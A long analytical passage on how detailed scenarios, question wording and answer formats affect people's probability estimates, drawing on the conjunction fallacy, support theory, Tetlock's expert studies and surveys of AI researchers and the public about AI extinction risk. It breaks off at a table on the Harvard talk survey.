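The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky retold the Istanbul experiment in *Burdensome Details* (2007), an essay on the website LessWrong. In the comments, a reader called joe5 objected that people may have been judging a conditional probability. When asked how likely it is that the Soviet Union invades Poland and relations break down, people may think they are being asked how likely a break is *if* the Soviet Union invades. They can correctly judge that to be more likely than a break overall.

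Tversky and Kahneman had considered this objection and tested it with the survey of men's health. They asked students what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave a larger percentage for the second group, and their estimates for that group averaged 45%. A new group of students answered the conditional question of what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and their estimates averaged 59%. If the students who made the error had been answering the conditional question, their average should have been about the same.

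This doesn't rule out that some of those students answered the conditional question. If half of them had done so and given 59%, and the others had given 31%, the average would still be 45%. Tversky and Kahneman think the conditional probability influences people's answers, because it is more natural to judge, and people may start from it and adjust too little.

The Istanbul figures are a better reason to doubt that most people misread the question. In 1982, an analyst who took a Soviet invasion of Poland as given would surely have put the probability of a complete break in relations far above 0.47%. An average that low makes sense only if most of the forecasters also took into account that an invasion was unlikely.

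Another reader, Nick Tarleton, offered a different defence. He suggested that reading about Poland may have reminded forecasters of a real danger that the others had overlooked. Suppose an analyst first puts the chance of a break at 0.14%, having thought only of trade disputes and spy scandals. After reading the question about Poland, the analyst decides that an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a break in 47% of cases. They now put the chance of an invasion and a break together at 0.47%, and of a break from any cause at about 0.6%. Both estimates are coherent, and 0.6% is an improvement on 0.14% if the 1% is reasonable.

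On this account, the mistake is the first group's estimate of 0.14%, which was too low because of a failure of imagination. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because Poland had been under martial law since December 1981 and professional analysts must have known that the Soviet Union might intervene. But they may not have thought of it while answering, which is how support theory explains most effects of wording.

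A third reader, Hastings, gave a purer example, shown here with a smaller number. Someone who can't tell by looking might put the probability that 8,633 is the product of two smaller whole numbers at 60%. The claim that 8,633 is 89 times 97 is more specific, but anyone with a pencil can check it and then be certain of it. Richard Kennaway replied that the multiplication is new information. Someone who has done it should be certain of both statements, and someone who hasn't still can't rationally judge the specific one more likely than the general one.

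A good scenario could work in the same way, by giving readers something to check that they would never have found alone. Their estimate for the outcome should then rise to at least the level of their estimate for the story. A story about AI can contain checkable claims, such as what current systems do in tests, but its later steps are usually matters of judgment.

In ordinary life, people also have a good reason to find a detailed account more believable. As a reader called FiftyTwo pointed out, a person who reports a neighbour's misdeed with a time and a place is more likely to be telling the truth than one who stays vague. The details are evidence of the speaker's honesty. But trusting detail misleads people when the speaker is describing next year, because nobody has witnessed it and the details are guesses.

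### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Researchers can test whether a story changes the judged probability of its ending only by asking people about the ending itself. Psychologists did this before the Istanbul study, usually by having people imagine an outcome and then say how likely it was.

Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll had some people imagine Gerald Ford winning and others imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group gave the candidate it had imagined winning a better chance than the other group did, Carroll reported in 1978. Everyone already knew that either man could win, and imagining a victory gave them no new information about the voters, so the imagined scenario itself probably raised the judged probability. However, some participants may have guessed what Carroll expected and answered accordingly, which is a risk in all studies of this design.

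Imagining an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students in Arizona about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, while others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as a vague sense of disorientation and an inflamed liver. In each group, some students only read the description, and others also had to imagine catching the illness and having its symptoms. Compared with students who only read the description, those who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

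The students seem to have taken the difficulty of imagining the illness as a sign that they wouldn't get it. Redden and Frederick similarly found that clumsy descriptions of a die roll lowered estimates, though there the effort went into understanding the words. If the same applies to AI, asking readers to picture a superintelligence acting in ways no human could foresee may leave some of them less worried than before. A story about a hacked power station might make them more worried, even if the writer considers it less likely. This assumes that people judge the future of civilisation as they judge a campus illness, but the students had plenty of experience of being ill, while readers have no experience of an AI catastrophe.

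In 1991, three years before he and Tversky published support theory, Derek Koehler reviewed the research on how imagining or explaining an event affects people's confidence that it will happen. He concluded that any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true increases their confidence in it. Someone explaining why a team will win starts by supposing that it has won. They then interpret the evidence as favoring a win and look for more evidence that does. When the task is over, they don't fully return to their earlier view.

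The increase shrinks, and often disappears, when people must also explain the opposite outcome. The formula for judged probability shows how this could happen. Suppose an outcome has a support of 3 and its alternative has a support of 5, so a person judges the outcome to be 37.5% likely. Explaining the outcome raises its support to 5 and its judged probability to 50%. Explaining the alternative then raises the alternative's support from 5 to 8, and the outcome's judged probability falls to 5/13, or about 38%.

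A person who has done both exercises ends up with nearly the same estimate as at the start, but has thought about many more reasons. Whether the estimate is better depends on how good those reasons were. The order of the exercises may also matter. Stephen Hoch found in 1984 that producing reasons on one side first interferes with producing reasons on the other, so a person who has just written a persuasive account of disaster may find it harder to think of reasons it might not happen.

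When someone's estimate rises after they read a scenario about an AI catastrophe, a rough test is for them to write an equally detailed account of how people avoid one. If the estimate drops back, the increase probably came from thinking mainly about how a catastrophe could happen. If it stays up, they may have learned something from the scenario that the second account gave them no reason to discount. The test isn't conclusive, because the estimate might also drop if the second account contains real information.

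### Political experts and their scenarios

Consultants have long sold scenario exercises to businesses as a way to reduce overconfidence. Clients imagine several futures in detail, including what could cause each one, and are supposed to become less sure of the future they expected. Philip Tetlock tried the method on political experts, using scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

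The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. As they thought about each future, they raised its probability without lowering the others to match, and afterwards the average expert's total for Canada was 158%. In Tetlock's words, it had become "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

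Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand ones. Foxes are the better forecasters in the rest of his book, but in the scenario exercise, totals rose most among foxes who specialised in the country concerned. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss the strange scenarios, which protected them from incoherence. Specialists could presumably supply more convincing details, and those who were foxes had no theory that ruled the details out. In the studies of fault trees and equal shares, by contrast, people who knew more about a subject were less affected by how a question divided it up.

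Caplan also reports that the exercise made forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened. This is weaker evidence of error than the total of 158%, since the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures can't add up to more than 100%, whatever happens to Quebec. Canada is still one country, but Quebec rejected sovereignty by only 50.6% to 49.4% in the referendum of October 1995, so an expert who had given separation a substantial probability was not obviously wrong.

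Some of the excess may have come from the number of futures rather than the stories about them. If the experts judged two broad possibilities before the exercise and eight narrower ones after it, the noise model with a misreading rate of about 0.10 would give totals of 100% and 158%. That rate is within the range that other studies imply. But the noise model doesn't explain why foxes inflated their totals more than hedgehogs.

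Probability judgments about the past can be inflated too. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2017, first printed in 2001), Tetlock and Lebow studied how professional observers of world politics reason about history. A covering law is a general rule meant to explain why things turned out as they did, such as that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace. Experts who were committed to such a law and liked to have questions settled were more likely to reject the idea that events had nearly gone another way.

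In one of the experiments, experts judged how likely the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been to end peacefully, as it did, and how likely it had been to end more violently. When they broke the violent endings down into more specific kinds and considered each, they gave those endings more probability, and their probabilities for peace and war added up to more than 1. The effect was again stronger in experts who had less need for a settled answer.

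Tetlock and Lebow's specific kinds of violent ending were closer to a list than a story, because together they made up the whole category. Support theory alone predicts the result. The Canadian exercise mixed lists with stories, since the experts considered several futures and also imagined how each would come about, so we can't attribute its 158% to storytelling alone.

People who work on AI risk resemble the Canada specialists in some respects. They know the subject well and are used to considering futures that sound strange to outsiders. Some also have a strong theory of how things will go, which limited the inflation among Tetlock's experts. But Tetlock's experts imagined many futures, so the inflation showed when their probabilities were added up. A researcher who spends years on ways that AI could go wrong, and far less time on ways that it could go right, would have an inflated probability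 of catastrophe and no total that revealed it. Experiments that give people arguments about AI risk test more directly whether this happens.

### What support theory predicts

Support theory allows the conjunction fallacy but doesn't predict it. The theory sets no minimum for the support of a packed description, so "a break in relations" may have more support than "an invasion of Poland and a break in relations", or less, as the Istanbul averages suggest. To predict which, a psychologist needs information from outside the theory, such as how strong the causal link is or how coherent the story is.

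One of the Linda experiments separates the effect of naming a possibility from the effect of asserting it. Tversky and Kahneman gave each student one of three statements and asked them to rate how likely it was on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Statement about Linda | Average rating |
|---|---|
| She is a bank teller | 3.3 |
| She is a bank teller, whether or not she is active in the feminist movement | 3.9 |
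| She is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement | 4.5 |

The first two statements describe the same event, and the third describes a narrower one. The second adds only a mention of feminism to the first, and its rating is 0.6 higher, as support theory predicts for an unpacking. The third excludes bank tellers who aren't feminists, but its rating is another 0.6 higher. Support theory doesn't cover this second increase. Tversky and Kahneman add that some students may have taken "whether or not" as a hint that Linda leans towards feminism, in which case part of the first increase isn't an unpacking effect either.

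The theory better explains how a story affects estimates of its ending. A story can add support for one route to the outcome, as a list can, and that support may carry over when people judge the outcome as a whole. The theory also implies that a detailed story about the alternative will lower the estimate again, as happens when people explain both outcomes.

But a route to an event doesn't make the event seem more likely just by coming to mind. Students who had just memorised the word "horses" gave the same answers about a child's dislike of pets as students who hadn't. People in the other studies had to do much more than remember a word. Carroll's participants had to treat a victory as real for a while, and those in the studies Koehler reviewed often had to give reasons as well.

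Support theory needs a further assumption to explain the Arizona illness study. Both groups of students who read about the difficult symptoms had the same information, but trying to imagine the illness lowered the estimates of the group that did so. In the theory, support doesn't have to depend on effort. One could add that people treat ease of imagining as evidence, so that struggling to picture an event reduces its support. That fits the result, but the explanation then comes from the added assumption, and the formula only converts support into a probability.

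### "Burdensome Details"

Yudkowsky applied these findings to people who write about the future. Adding details to a prediction can make it sound more plausible, although each detail makes it less probable. Readers may also accept a bundle of unsupported claims because a few of them sound strong. Yudkowsky is best known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, and his warning applies to much of the writing on his side of the debate, as well as to stories in which AI cures every disease.

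His remedy is to treat each added detail as a burden that needs its own evidence. He suggests thinking in terms of a claim's absurdity, the negative logarithm of its probability, so that less probable claims score higher. When people combine claims, they should add the absurdities. With logarithms to base 2, a step with a 70% chance has an absurdity of about 0.51. Five such steps total 2.57, which corresponds to the five-step story's 17% probability. A reader who averages the absurdities instead gets 0.51 and comes away thinking the whole story is about 70% likely.

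Averaging can't fully explain why people overrate stories. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about Peter, a runner whose best mile was just over four minutes. Almost half ranked "a second half-mile under 1:55 and a mile under four minutes" as more probable than either part alone. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers averaged. The fast second half explains how Peter could break four minutes, and the students seem to have judged the combination more probable because its parts fit together.

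A reader called Richard responded to the essay by objecting that futurists seldom mean their stories literally. They mean that something like this will happen, and they use a specific case because many people struggle with abstract claims. *Frankenstein* had no chance of coming true as written, but its readers understood the danger of reckless experiments better than they would have from a general statement. The objection is fair for anyone who reads a scenario this way. They should judge the wider claim, and the improbability of the particular laboratory or date is no argument against it. But Richard conceded that some readers will mistake the invented details for the claim itself.

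So adding detail makes a story less probable, but not its ending. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people who judge by scenarios tend to overrate outcomes that need a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and to underrate outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. If the five steps at 70% are the stages of a plan, the plan has an 83% chance of failing, even though no single way of failing makes a good story. People disagree about whether AI catastrophe is more like the success of a plan or its failure, and multiplying the probabilities of its stages assumes that it resembles success. Vivid stories will make losing control of AI look too likely if it happens only when a long series of things goes wrong. But if people keep control only when a long series of things goes right, stories of success will look too likely, and thinking in scenarios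 could make people worry too little.

Tversky and Kahneman found that the conjunction fallacy was less common when they asked about 100 men instead of percentages. The share of students who made the error on the heart attack question fell from 65% to 25%, and to 11% in a group that first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55. People apparently find it easier to see that one group lies inside another when they can picture its members. Someone estimating the risk from AI could similarly imagine 100 versions of the next decade, count those that end in catastrophe, and then count those that end in catastrophe the way the story describes. They would be unlikely to give the story the higher count, though they could still overestimate both.

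## How question wording changes estimates of AI extinction risk

In 2022 and 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. It worded the question in several ways and chose at random who saw which wording, so its surveys are close to an experiment on descriptions of AI catastrophe. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 738 researchers took part in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published in a leading AI venue. Only about one in six of those invited replied. Those who replied may have been more or less worried than the rest, but this can't explain a difference between two wordings, because the wordings were assigned at random.

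### Extinction from AI, and from AI that people can't control

Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question. The basic version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, new in 2023, added "within the next 100 years" to the basic version. In a separate question, all respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The means and medians in the first three rows below come from an earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

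| What the question asked about | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" as one of five outcomes | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 38% |

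The second event is narrower than the first. If terrorists used an obedient AI to design a virus that killed everyone, that would count as extinction caused by AI advances, but nobody would have lost control of the AI. The second event therefore can't be more probable than the first under the extension rule, but its median estimate was twice as high in both years.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% makes the effect look larger than it is. In 2023, the median answer to the basic question was 5%, so at least half of the people who saw it answered 5% or less. Another 47% answered 10% or more, which leaves at most 3% in between. When answers bunch at round numbers like this, a small shift in responses can make the median jump from one to the next. Here it moved from 5% to 10% when only about four more people in every hundred answered at least 10%. The means are a better guide, and in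 2023 they differed by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference in 2022 was 4.8 points, but the two groups had only 149 and 162 people, so it could have been due to chance.

The wording probably does have an effect of a few points, with the narrower event getting the higher estimate even though it can't be more probable than the broader one. The nearest parallel is the forecasters in Istanbul, who gave a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations a higher probability than other forecasters gave to the break alone. Unlike "future AI advances", "inability to control" gives a reason why people would die. This isn't unpacking, because naming the loss of control excludes the other routes. Random noise in people's answers would not make the estimate for the narrower event higher, at least if both wordings were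 equally noisy.

The difference between the estimates may have a more ordinary explanation. Some researchers may have read the question as conditional and judged how likely extinction is *if* people can't control AI. Others may have taken the wording as a hint that loss of control was the danger to worry about. And since no one answered both versions, we can't say that any individual researcher was incoherent.

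Adding a time limit had the opposite effect, lowering the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%, though a drop of that size could be chance. The estimate should fall, because a time limit also narrows the event. A time limit gives people no reason to expect a disaster, so it is a useful contrast to the wording about control.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that the answers to the different wordings support one another. If some people put the risk at 5% or more within a hundred years, and others put it at 5% or more from a specific version of the problem, then the group must think that the risk from all versions over all time is at least 5%. This reasoning holds if people's judgments are coherent. But applied to the control question, it implies that the group puts the total risk at 10% or more, while the people asked about the total gave a median of 5%. Under each wording,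 the typical researcher doesn't regard the risk as negligible, but the answers are too inconsistent for one to set a minimum for another.

None of the three versions tests support theory's prediction about lists. A test would ask one group the basic question and another group about extinction caused by AI "through loss of control, deliberate misuse, war or in any other way". The 2023 survey came closest with a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half the respondents read a definition with four examples of such research, and half read the same definition with a fifth example, about bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no difference between the groups, which totalled 1,329 people. This is only slight evidence against an effect of lists among AI researchers, because the question was about priorities rather than probabilities, and adding one example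 to an already long definition is a small change.

In 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" in the last row of the table was 9%, while the mean across the three direct questions was nearly 17%. This is odd because "extremely bad" seems at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the question asked people to assume that the powerful AI exists, which should raise the estimate. The respondents were almost entirely the same people, so a difference between groups can't explain the gap.

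The students who predicted the Oscars also gave a strong film a lower probability when they divided 100% among all five nominees than when they judged it first, as both the discounted residual and the equal-share account predict. But the AI survey used the same format in 2022, when the gap was much smaller, so something else must have contributed. Question order may have played a part, because the direct question came at the end, after people had spent 15 minutes thinking about AI. Some researchers may also consider a permanent loss of human power bad but not extremely bad.

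According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the question had asked about extinction *or* disempowerment, and nobody knows how respondents divided their 5% between the two. AI Impacts acknowledges this, and adds that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

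AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were coming soon. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a different survey, which appeared in November 2026. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, whereas about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents had preferred slower progress in 2023. Opinion may well have moved, but the change in wording could account for part of the rise. In 2023, AI Impacts asked which speed of progress would make people "most optimistic for humanity's future", and someone can favour a slowdown as a precaution without feeling more optimistic about it.

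### All tasks and all occupations

The same surveys' questions about timing produced a much larger gap. AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. It told both groups to consider only whether the machines could be built, not whether anyone would use them. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In 2022 the dates were 2060 and 2164, and in 2016 the gap was also more than sixty years.

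Grace and colleagues call this surprising, because an occupation seems to be either a complicated task or a collection of tasks. If so, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations can't be later than the date for tasks. But during a later argument about another survey, a researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, said that one could reasonably dispute whether the two are the same event. A ward sister, for instance, takes temperatures and fills in charts, but she also decides which patient can wait. Read literally, "every task" seems to me to include that decision, since she makes it as part of her work. But few people read survey questions literally, and someone who takes "task" to mean a short, well-defined piece of work has good reason to give a later date for occupations.

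The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues suspect that "occupation" made people think of physical work, or of employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instructions.

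Support theory can partly explain how questions about particular jobs affect forecasts of full automation. Full automation requires every occupation to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons and picked the hardest job they can think of has, in effect, unpacked the alternative, "at least one occupation still needs people". That should add support to the alternative and make the forecast date later. This can't be the whole explanation, because the forecasts also put the automation of AI research, a single occupation and the one respondents know best, later than the automation of every task. Something about the idea of an occupation seems to make people forecast later dates, even when they consider only one.

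The gap is real, but seventy years is a poor measure of it, because its size also depends on how the researchers extrapolated from the answers. Half the respondents gave the probability that full automation would be possible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The year 2116 was 93 years away, beyond every date these respondents were asked about, so their contribution to that forecast comes from a curve the researchers fitted to their three answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and averaging such curves require judgment. At the 10% point, which needs less extrapolation, the forecasts were ten years apart, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

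The question about tasks provides a cleaner comparison. Half the respondents received fixed years and supplied probabilities, while the other half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied years. The event, its definition and the assumption about science were identical. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17 years. Neither version listed separate possibilities, so unpacking can't explain the difference. It came from the form of the answer, even though the respondents were AI researchers, who work with numbers every day.

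### Percentages and odds

The answer format has had a far greater effect on members of the public. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a survey of 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for odds in the form "1 in X", after giving examples of unlikely events, including one quoted by AI Impacts, the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller. Grace and colleagues describe a similar gap, of nearly six orders of magnitude, in answers about extinction caused by AI.

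This isn't unpacking either, because neither version listed ways humanity might die out or survive. The descriptions of the focal hypothesis and its alternative stayed the same. In the formula, a probability of 5% means that survival has 19 times the support of extinction. For the answer to become 1 in 15 million, that ratio would have to grow nearly 800,000 times, although the graduates had learned nothing about extinction in between. It is easier to understand the change as a difference in how people turn a vague impression into a number.

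A person who thinks extinction is "very unlikely" and has to give a percentage will probably pick a small whole number. Odds can express much smaller probabilities without decimals, and the lightning example gives people a comparison: anyone who thinks extinction is less likely than a death by lightning has to write a number above 300,000. The examples may also have suggested that the researchers expected very large numbers. Because the follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, its results don't show how much each contributed. Separating the two effects would take two more groups, one giving percentages after reading the examples and one giving odds without them.

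We shouldn't treat the smaller figure as what people really believed. Spread over the years to 2100, 1 in 15 million is less than one chance in a billion per year, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. The graduates' median in odds was tens of thousands of times smaller than the superforecasters' figure, even though the graduates were judging extinction from any cause, which can't be less likely than extinction caused by AI.

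Grace doubts that the researchers in her own surveys also wrote 5% when they meant something minuscule. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many others answered 10% or 50%, and those answers would need reinterpreting too. This is a good argument against simple rounding, but random noise could still turn a tiny credence into an answer of several per cent. The argument also makes the graduates' answers harder to explain. If their 5% wasn't a rounded version of 1 in 15 million, then either the examples changed what the graduates thought, or they had no settled credence to report in either format.

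Grace and colleagues suggest that knowledge of AI and training in mathematics may make researchers less susceptible to such examples. They add that researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a higher median estimate (9%) than those who had thought about it little (5%), although longer thought presumably exposes people to other low-probability events. But they acknowledge that people who already expect a catastrophe have more reason to keep thinking about it. Giving AI researchers the odds question with the lightning example would test their susceptibility more directly than either argument, but nobody has done so. The factor of two in researchers' forecasts of dates suggests that the example would affect them too, though it is weak evidence of how far a probability of 5% would move.

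Grace wrote in 2025 that, to her knowledge, the effect had been observed only once. That November, a researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute said that the effect reflects the difficulty of measuring small probabilities, and that critics shouldn't confuse it with the influence of wording in general. He said the institute was building tests of both into its new expert panel. The distinction is useful for AI risk because a better scale might fix the effect if the scale causes it, but no scale would remove a difference between estimates for "AI advances" and "inability to control AI".

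### Three scenarios and a share of the votes

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of AI scientists, economists, company staff, policy specialists, superforecasters and the public. One question, which soon led to a dispute, gave them three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, each several paragraphs long and labelled slow, moderate or rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write a song as good as a record label's, and plan and book a family holiday. Household robots could make a cup of coffee.

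*Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Critics on the forum where it was posted raised two objections.

One objection was that even the slow scenario demanded a great deal of progress, and that people who expected less had no option to choose. The institute replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality *best*, so the slow one also covered anything slower. It added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. With "best" in the question, the three options do cover every future, but the wording could still have affected the answers. Calling a demanding scenario "slow" may change what people regard as normal progress, and a fourth option, such as "little change since 2025", might have drawn answers away from the other three. The experiments on hospital diagnoses suggest that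 it would. But the institute used only one version of the question, so the survey can't show whether the wording affected the answers.

The other objection was that the experts hadn't given probabilities. The question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when looking back from the end of 2030. Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everybody will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. A second is certain that progress will be middling, but that 23% of the panel will still call it rapid. Both should answer 23%. The announcement describes the first panellist correctly, but the second thinks rapid progress has practically no chance.

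The institute asked about votes because there is no official measure of whether progress was rapid, but the panel's votes will be counted, so it can reward the people who predict the count well. Most readers, however, cared about whether progress would be rapid. The institute changed its wording in December 2025, and the report now gives the result as the average expert expecting 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

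The experts' answers stayed the same, and only the description of the question changed after they had answered, so this case needs no psychological explanation. The headlines about a 5% chance of extinction were wrong in the same way, because they attached a number to an event the experts hadn't been asked about.

Disagreement over what the scenarios mean can also affect estimates of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert estimated that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have slid into authoritarianism by 2040. Experts who disagree about whether slow progress has already happened may also have different ideas of rapid progress when they answer.

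## What happens when people read or hear a case for AI catastrophe

Researchers can also keep the question's wording the same and ask it before and after people read or hear a case for AI catastrophe. Estimates usually rise in these studies, but the average rise has ranged from about one to eleven percentage points.

### Ten arguments and a decoy

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of the American public, with about 570 people in total and 500 in the largest. Each person first judged how likely very advanced AI, if developed, is to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and judged the probability again.

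The arguments were short and abstract. In the versions printed in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the "catastrophic tools" argument is that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI is also dangerous because it will speed up their development and give more people access to them. The "second species" argument is that humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so AI with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. None of the ten describes how a particular catastrophe would unfold.

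Before reading anything, people gave an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. In the largest poll, 20% of them (about 100 people) then raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it, and 65% kept it the same. The average rise for the ten arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the poll is fairly weak evidence that the arguments raised estimates at all.

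The input method also affected people's answers. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider, and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers most, in both directions, probably because it is hard to return a slider to a half-remembered number. Button users changed their answers about as often as people who typed, which is odd because a button answer changes only when the estimate moves into a different range. Button users also gave substantially lower estimates before anyone had read an argument. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suspects that having buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

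Even the 1.3 points depend partly on how AI Impacts scored the answers. It counted each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, so "1–5%" became about 2% and "5–25%" became about 11%. A change of opinion from 4.9% to 5.1% would therefore count as a rise of nine points.

One of the eleven texts was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, perhaps because they were rating how well it showed that AI will make music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, ahead of two of the real arguments. The ratings are poor evidence of what changed people's minds. One person, for example, rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

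The argument from expert opinion was the least effective. A reader of the results pointed out that its text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. More than half the respondents had started above that. Someone who says 24% and then learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate, so the result may not mean that the argument failed to persuade.

The arguments that raised estimates most described familiar human problems getting out of hand: people using new power to create futures that others would hate, dangerous tools spreading, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent raised estimates less. This resembles the experiments with lists, where naming an item tended to raise the judged probability only if people found the item well supported.

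### What the counterarguments did

In the earliest poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath each argument. Of the people polled, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. AI Impacts dropped the counterarguments from two later polls, and in those polls estimates rose overall.

A split of 21 to 7 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But there were only 40 people, and the comparison is between polls run at different times rather than between groups randomly assigned to see the counterarguments or not.

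People who imagine an outcome and then explain its opposite usually end up about where they began. Among these readers, most of those who changed their estimates lowered them. Support theory can describe the fall as support added to "no catastrophe", an alternative that the question leaves packed. But the counterarguments mostly attack a premise rather than describe ways for things to go well. One is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and haven't come to dominate them. Someone who was vaguely alarmed may reasonably decide that the case is weaker than they had supposed once they see it written out with a decent objection.

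The objections came last, which may also matter. One reader suggested printing a reply under each objection, which AI Impacts hadn't done, to see whether people respond to the content or to whichever side speaks last.

### News items and an evening at Harvard

Longer and richer material has been associated with larger increases. Existential Risk Observatory's *The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication* reports ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it 4.8 points more than articles did.

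Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven other items (*AI x-risk in the news*). The average rise per item was between about 4 and 11 points. It was largest for an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, and among the smallest for another *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy. The organisation suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more, but trust in the outlet can't explain a gap between two articles in the same magazine. Each article had 50 readers, so the gap might be due to chance.

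Longer articles were associated with a larger increase in the share of people who named AI among the most likely causes of extinction. Length is the closest thing to a measure of detail in these surveys, but it is a rough one. No one gave different readers shorter and longer versions of the same article, so the longer articles may have had better arguments or more famous authors. For several items, the average rose considerably while the median hardly changed, which suggests that a few people with very large increases account for much of the result.

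The best-documented example is a public book talk that Nate Soares gave to about 180 people at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the talk.

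Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one and 54 did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the size of that jump is due to the answer format. People chose among seven ranges, Kestin and Soares scored each range by its midpoint, and the median answer moved up one range. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose only from 57% to 65%.

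| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
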